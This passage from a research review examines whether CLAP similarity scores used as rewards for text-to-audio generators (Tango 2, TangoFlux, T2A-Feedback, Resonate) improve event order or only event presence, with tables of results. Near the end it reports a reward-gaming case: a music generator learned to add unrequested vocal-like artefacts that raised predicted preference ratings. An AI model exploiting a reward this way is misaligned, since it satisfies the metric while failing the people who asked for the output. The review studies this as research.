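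On the templates and stories, CLAP-ranked training raised the share of complete clips by 4 to 8 points and changed order accuracy by about one point in either direction. This is close to what the derivation predicts. For prompts with three sounds, the share of fully correct clips rose from 32.8% to 37.3%. It would have reached 36.9% even if order accuracy had stayed the same, so nearly all the improvement came from including the sounds more often.

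AudioCaps is a partial exception, because order accuracy there rose by 2.7 points. But the same clips scored slightly lower when the judge's orderings were compared pair by pair (91.8% against 92.6%), so this is weak evidence that the CLAP reward improved how the generator orders events.

More rounds of CLAP-ranked training didn't change the pattern. The finished TangoFlux's share of complete clips on the templates and stories was 8 to 13 points higher than its starting version's, but its order accuracy rose on two of the four sets and fell on the other two.

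Judge-ranked training improved order accuracy by 12 to 13 points for prompts with three or four sounds, but raised the CLAP score on AudioCaps only from 0.365 to 0.375. CLAP-ranked training raised it to 0.379. The finished TangoFlux scored higher still, at 0.397, but its order accuracy on AudioCaps was 3.4 points below that of the judge-trained model, so a developer choosing between the two by CLAP score would pick the one that is worse at order.

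The evaluator is closely related to the model that ranked the training pairs, so the two may make the same mistakes. Two human checks reduce this concern. On 150 clips from several generators, human annotators agreed with the evaluator about order 93.5% of the time. Three listeners also rated how well 50 clips matched their prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.39 before training, 3.55 after CLAP-ranked training and 4.28 after judge-ranked training. Sound quality hardly differed.

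The order figures are also harder to compare because each model's accuracy comes from a different set of clips. A generator that includes all the sounds for harder prompts may have more trouble ordering them. This could hide a small gain from CLAP-ranked training, but it can't easily explain why judge-ranked training improved both measures.

### Where Tango 2's information about order comes from

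*Tango 2* reports some improvement in order, which seems to contradict this. The improvement probably comes from the part of its training data that doesn't rely on CLAP to detect order. Majumder and colleagues had GPT-4 reorder the events in AudioCaps captions or change them in other ways. Tango then generated a clip from each version, and the clip from the altered caption became the loser in the preference pair.

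CLAP's only role was to filter these pairs. The winner had to score higher than the loser against the original prompt, by at least 0.05 in one version of LAION-CLAP and 0.08 in another. A pair that differed only in order would rarely pass, because its scores would be nearly equal. The 4,752 pairs that passed had an average gap of 0.191, about the same as the other pairs in the dataset, so most of them probably differed in more than order. But their losers still came from altered prompts, and the filter didn't remove any information about order that those losers contained.

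Some of GPT-4's supposedly incorrect versions were flawed. In one published example, a man speaks and then a sewing machine runs. One of the versions has the sewing machine run after the man speaks, which is the same order. Other versions replace the sewing machine with a blender or the man with a woman.

On a set of prompts that test timing, the ordering error rate fell only slightly, from 0.882 to 0.870, and without the reordered prompts it was 0.88. CLAP ranking alone didn't raise the CLAP score, which stayed at 0.54 when Majumder and colleagues trained only on clips from unaltered prompts and reached 0.57 with the full data.

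Kuan and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They trained their generator on Audio-Alpaca, the dataset from *Tango 2*, as well as on their own CLAP-ranked pairs. Its order accuracy on the templates and stories was 2 to 7 points higher with Audio-Alpaca. For example, it was 39.9% against 32.9% for prompts with four sounds.

This also affects how to read the tuning results in *T2A-Feedback*. Wang and colleagues built a larger preference dataset, with about 250,000 clips from three generators, and ranked the clips by three scores. For the first score, which measures whether sounds are missing, a language model splits the prompt into events and a separation model extracts the matching sound for each one. CLAP then compares each event with its extracted sound, and the lowest similarity becomes the clip's score. For the second, which measures event order, a program finds when each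 extracted sound starts and compares their order with the order in the prompt. The third score predicts sound quality.

They tuned the generator Make-an-Audio 2 with DPO on this dataset and, for comparison, on Audio-Alpaca. They tested it on AudioCaps and on 100 story-like prompts with about four events each. For the stories, the table shows how often the tuned model beat the original.

| Measure | Audio-Alpaca | T2A-Feedback |
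|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps: automatic order score (0.53 before tuning) | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Stories: better order, by the automatic score | 52% | 64% |
| Stories: better order, according to listeners | 64% | 62% |
| Stories: more of the sounds present, according to listeners | 65% | 68% |
| Stories: better sound quality, according to listeners | 59% | 68% |

The new dataset is 12 points ahead on the automatic score for order, but the two listeners heard no such advantage. Their judgement deserves more weight, because the automatic score correlated only 0.52 with human annotations of order and, on recordings with three events, ranked the true caption above the reversed one only 57.6% of the time. The score also helped to rank the training data, so a generator tuned on that data may also be rated highly where the score is wrong.

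For listeners, the new dataset's clearest advantage was sound quality. The 64% for Audio-Alpaca does not show that CLAP can rank clips by order, because Audio-Alpaca includes the reordered prompts. *T2A-Feedback* includes no comparison with pairs ranked by CLAP alone.

### Using the score directly in reinforcement learning

In their GRPO experiments, Gu and colleagues found that training directly on the CLAP score raises it but has drawbacks. They first trained TangoFlux further on richer captions written by a language model, then compared several rewards. Besides the CLAP score, they measured the Fréchet distance, which is lower when generated clips as a group resemble real ones, and a divergence that is lower when a sound tagger gives a generated clip and its real counterpart similar labels.

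| Reward | Fréchet distance | Label divergence | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 161.9 | 1.028 | 0.546 |
| CLAP score only | 171.8 | 1.060 | 0.565 |
| All three measures | 158.8 | 1.012 | 0.567 |

When the CLAP score was the only reward, the other two measures got worse. The combined reward improved all three, and its CLAP score was at least as high as with the CLAP-only reward. But the gains in CLAP score are smaller than the published margins of about 0.03. The richer captions had a far larger effect, raising the score from 0.326 to 0.546 before reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues didn't test event order, so we can't tell from their results whether the reward affected it.

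In *Resonate*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two rewards in GRPO training: the CLAP score and AQAScore, which is based on a yes/no question put to an audio language model. They cite CLAP's bag-of-words behaviour as a reason to replace the CLAP score. Their 1,500 test prompts contain several events, some in sequence and some at the same time.

| Reward | CLAP score | AQAScore | Production quality |
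|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.458 | 0.651 | 5.92 |
| CLAP score | 0.479 | 0.711 | 6.06 |
| AQAScore | 0.476 | 0.737 | 6.06 |

Training with the CLAP reward raised AQAScore about 70% as much as training with AQAScore itself. Li and colleagues trained with Qwen2.5-Omni and evaluated with Qwen3-Omni, but asked both the same question. Much of what a better judge rewards is apparently the presence of the right sounds, which CLAP can reward too. The remaining 30% of the gain could reflect order, but AQAScore doesn't separate order from presence. Listeners rated only the model trained with AQAScore, so it is unclear whether they would have heard a difference between the two models.

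A generator can also raise a reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a case from instrumental music in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*. They trained a model to predict which music people prefer, partly from CLAP embeddings, and gave their generator each training clip's predicted rating as an extra input. The ratings partly tracked whether a clip contained vocals. When the ratings came from the full mixes, the generator learned to add vocal-like artefacts to music that should have been instrumental. Rating only the instrumental parts greatly reduced the problem.

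This reward resembles the fixed preference in the derivation, since the ratings favoured a sound the prompts hadn't requested. But the generator didn't optimise this reward directly, and the reward wasn't the CLAP score.

Repeated training on the same pairs causes a different problem. When Hung and colleagues reused their first set of CLAP-ranked pairs, the CLAP score peaked in the second round and then fell. When they used new clips in each round, it kept rising until the fourth. Kuan and colleagues found a similar decline when they reused judge-ranked pairs, so the problem isn't specific to CLAP.

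### The case for the score

Text-to-audio generators often leave out sounds named in the prompt. In Kuan and colleagues' tests, the starting model left out at least one sound for about half the prompts with three sounds and three quarters of those with four. Using the score as a reward helps such a model, even if the score only checks for the named sounds.

Training on CLAP-ranked pairs can even work better than training on human labels. In the BATON dataset, people marked whether clips fitted their prompts, considering both which sounds were present and their order. Kuan and colleagues got more fully correct clips with CLAP-ranked pairs than with BATON on both the templates and the stories. For stories, 41.3% of clips were fully correct after training on CLAP-ranked pairs and 35.5% after training on BATON, compared with 35.3% before training. However, the CLAP-ranked pairs came from the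 generator itself, which may have given them an advantage over a fixed dataset.

Listeners' ratings also support the score. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated Tango 2's fit to the prompt at 4.07 and Tango's at 3.77. On 50 difficult prompts, listeners ranked TangoFlux first for fit on average, ahead of Tango 2 and two other generators. But TangoFlux differs from those models in design and training data, so its CLAP-ranked training may not be the main reason for its higher ranking.

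The score can help without any training. Hung and colleagues generated up to 15 clips per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With 15 clips, the label divergence from the real recordings fell slightly, from 1.15 to 1.11, so the selected clips seem to have contained more suitable sounds. The rise in the CLAP score, from 0.480 to 0.502, is less informative because they selected the clips using another version of LAION-CLAP.

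That overlap weakens Hung and colleagues' claim that TangoFlux captures relationships between events. They base it on results such as TangoFlux's lead over Tango 2 in CLAP score, which was 0.033 on all the AudioCaps prompts and 0.036 on those with several events. The two leads differ by only 0.003, and a higher CLAP score could simply mean that more of the events are present. Training with one version of CLAP and evaluating with another can reduce overfitting to one version's quirks, but it doesn't reveal a fault that both share.

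The score also takes little enough compute to rank very large numbers of clips. *T2A-Feedback* works within the score's limits by comparing one extracted sound at a time with one short description, which requires no information about order. On AudioCaps, this event-by-event version ranked the true caption above one with an added event 90.9% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the score of the whole clip.

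### A repaired CLAP as the reward

No published study seems to have trained a generator using T-CLAP, CompA-CLAP or another CLAP model modified to handle event order as the reward. Yuan and colleagues used T-CLAP to encode the prompt for a generator, which they trained in the ordinary way. *T2A-Feedback* changed how it applied CLAP but did not modify CLAP itself.

T-CLAP's results on recording choice suggest that the experiment would be worthwhile. Suppose that a generator gets the order right in 60% of its clips, and that a score picks the better of two clips which differ in nothing else. Both clips are right 36% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. T-CLAP chose the right spliced recording in 72.0% of cases, so the selected clip would have the right order with a probability of

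$$0.36+0.48\times 0.72\approx 0.71$$

LAION-CLAP scores 53.2% on the same test, which would give a result of 0.62, hardly better than no selection. The calculation optimistically assumes that T-CLAP does as well on generated clips as on joined recordings of familiar sounds.

A repaired model could also introduce a new error if it only matches the order in which a caption names the sounds. Training on its score could make the generator better at "before" and "then" but worse at "after". To rule this out, a developer could first test the reward with one caption for each word and two matched recordings, one in each order.
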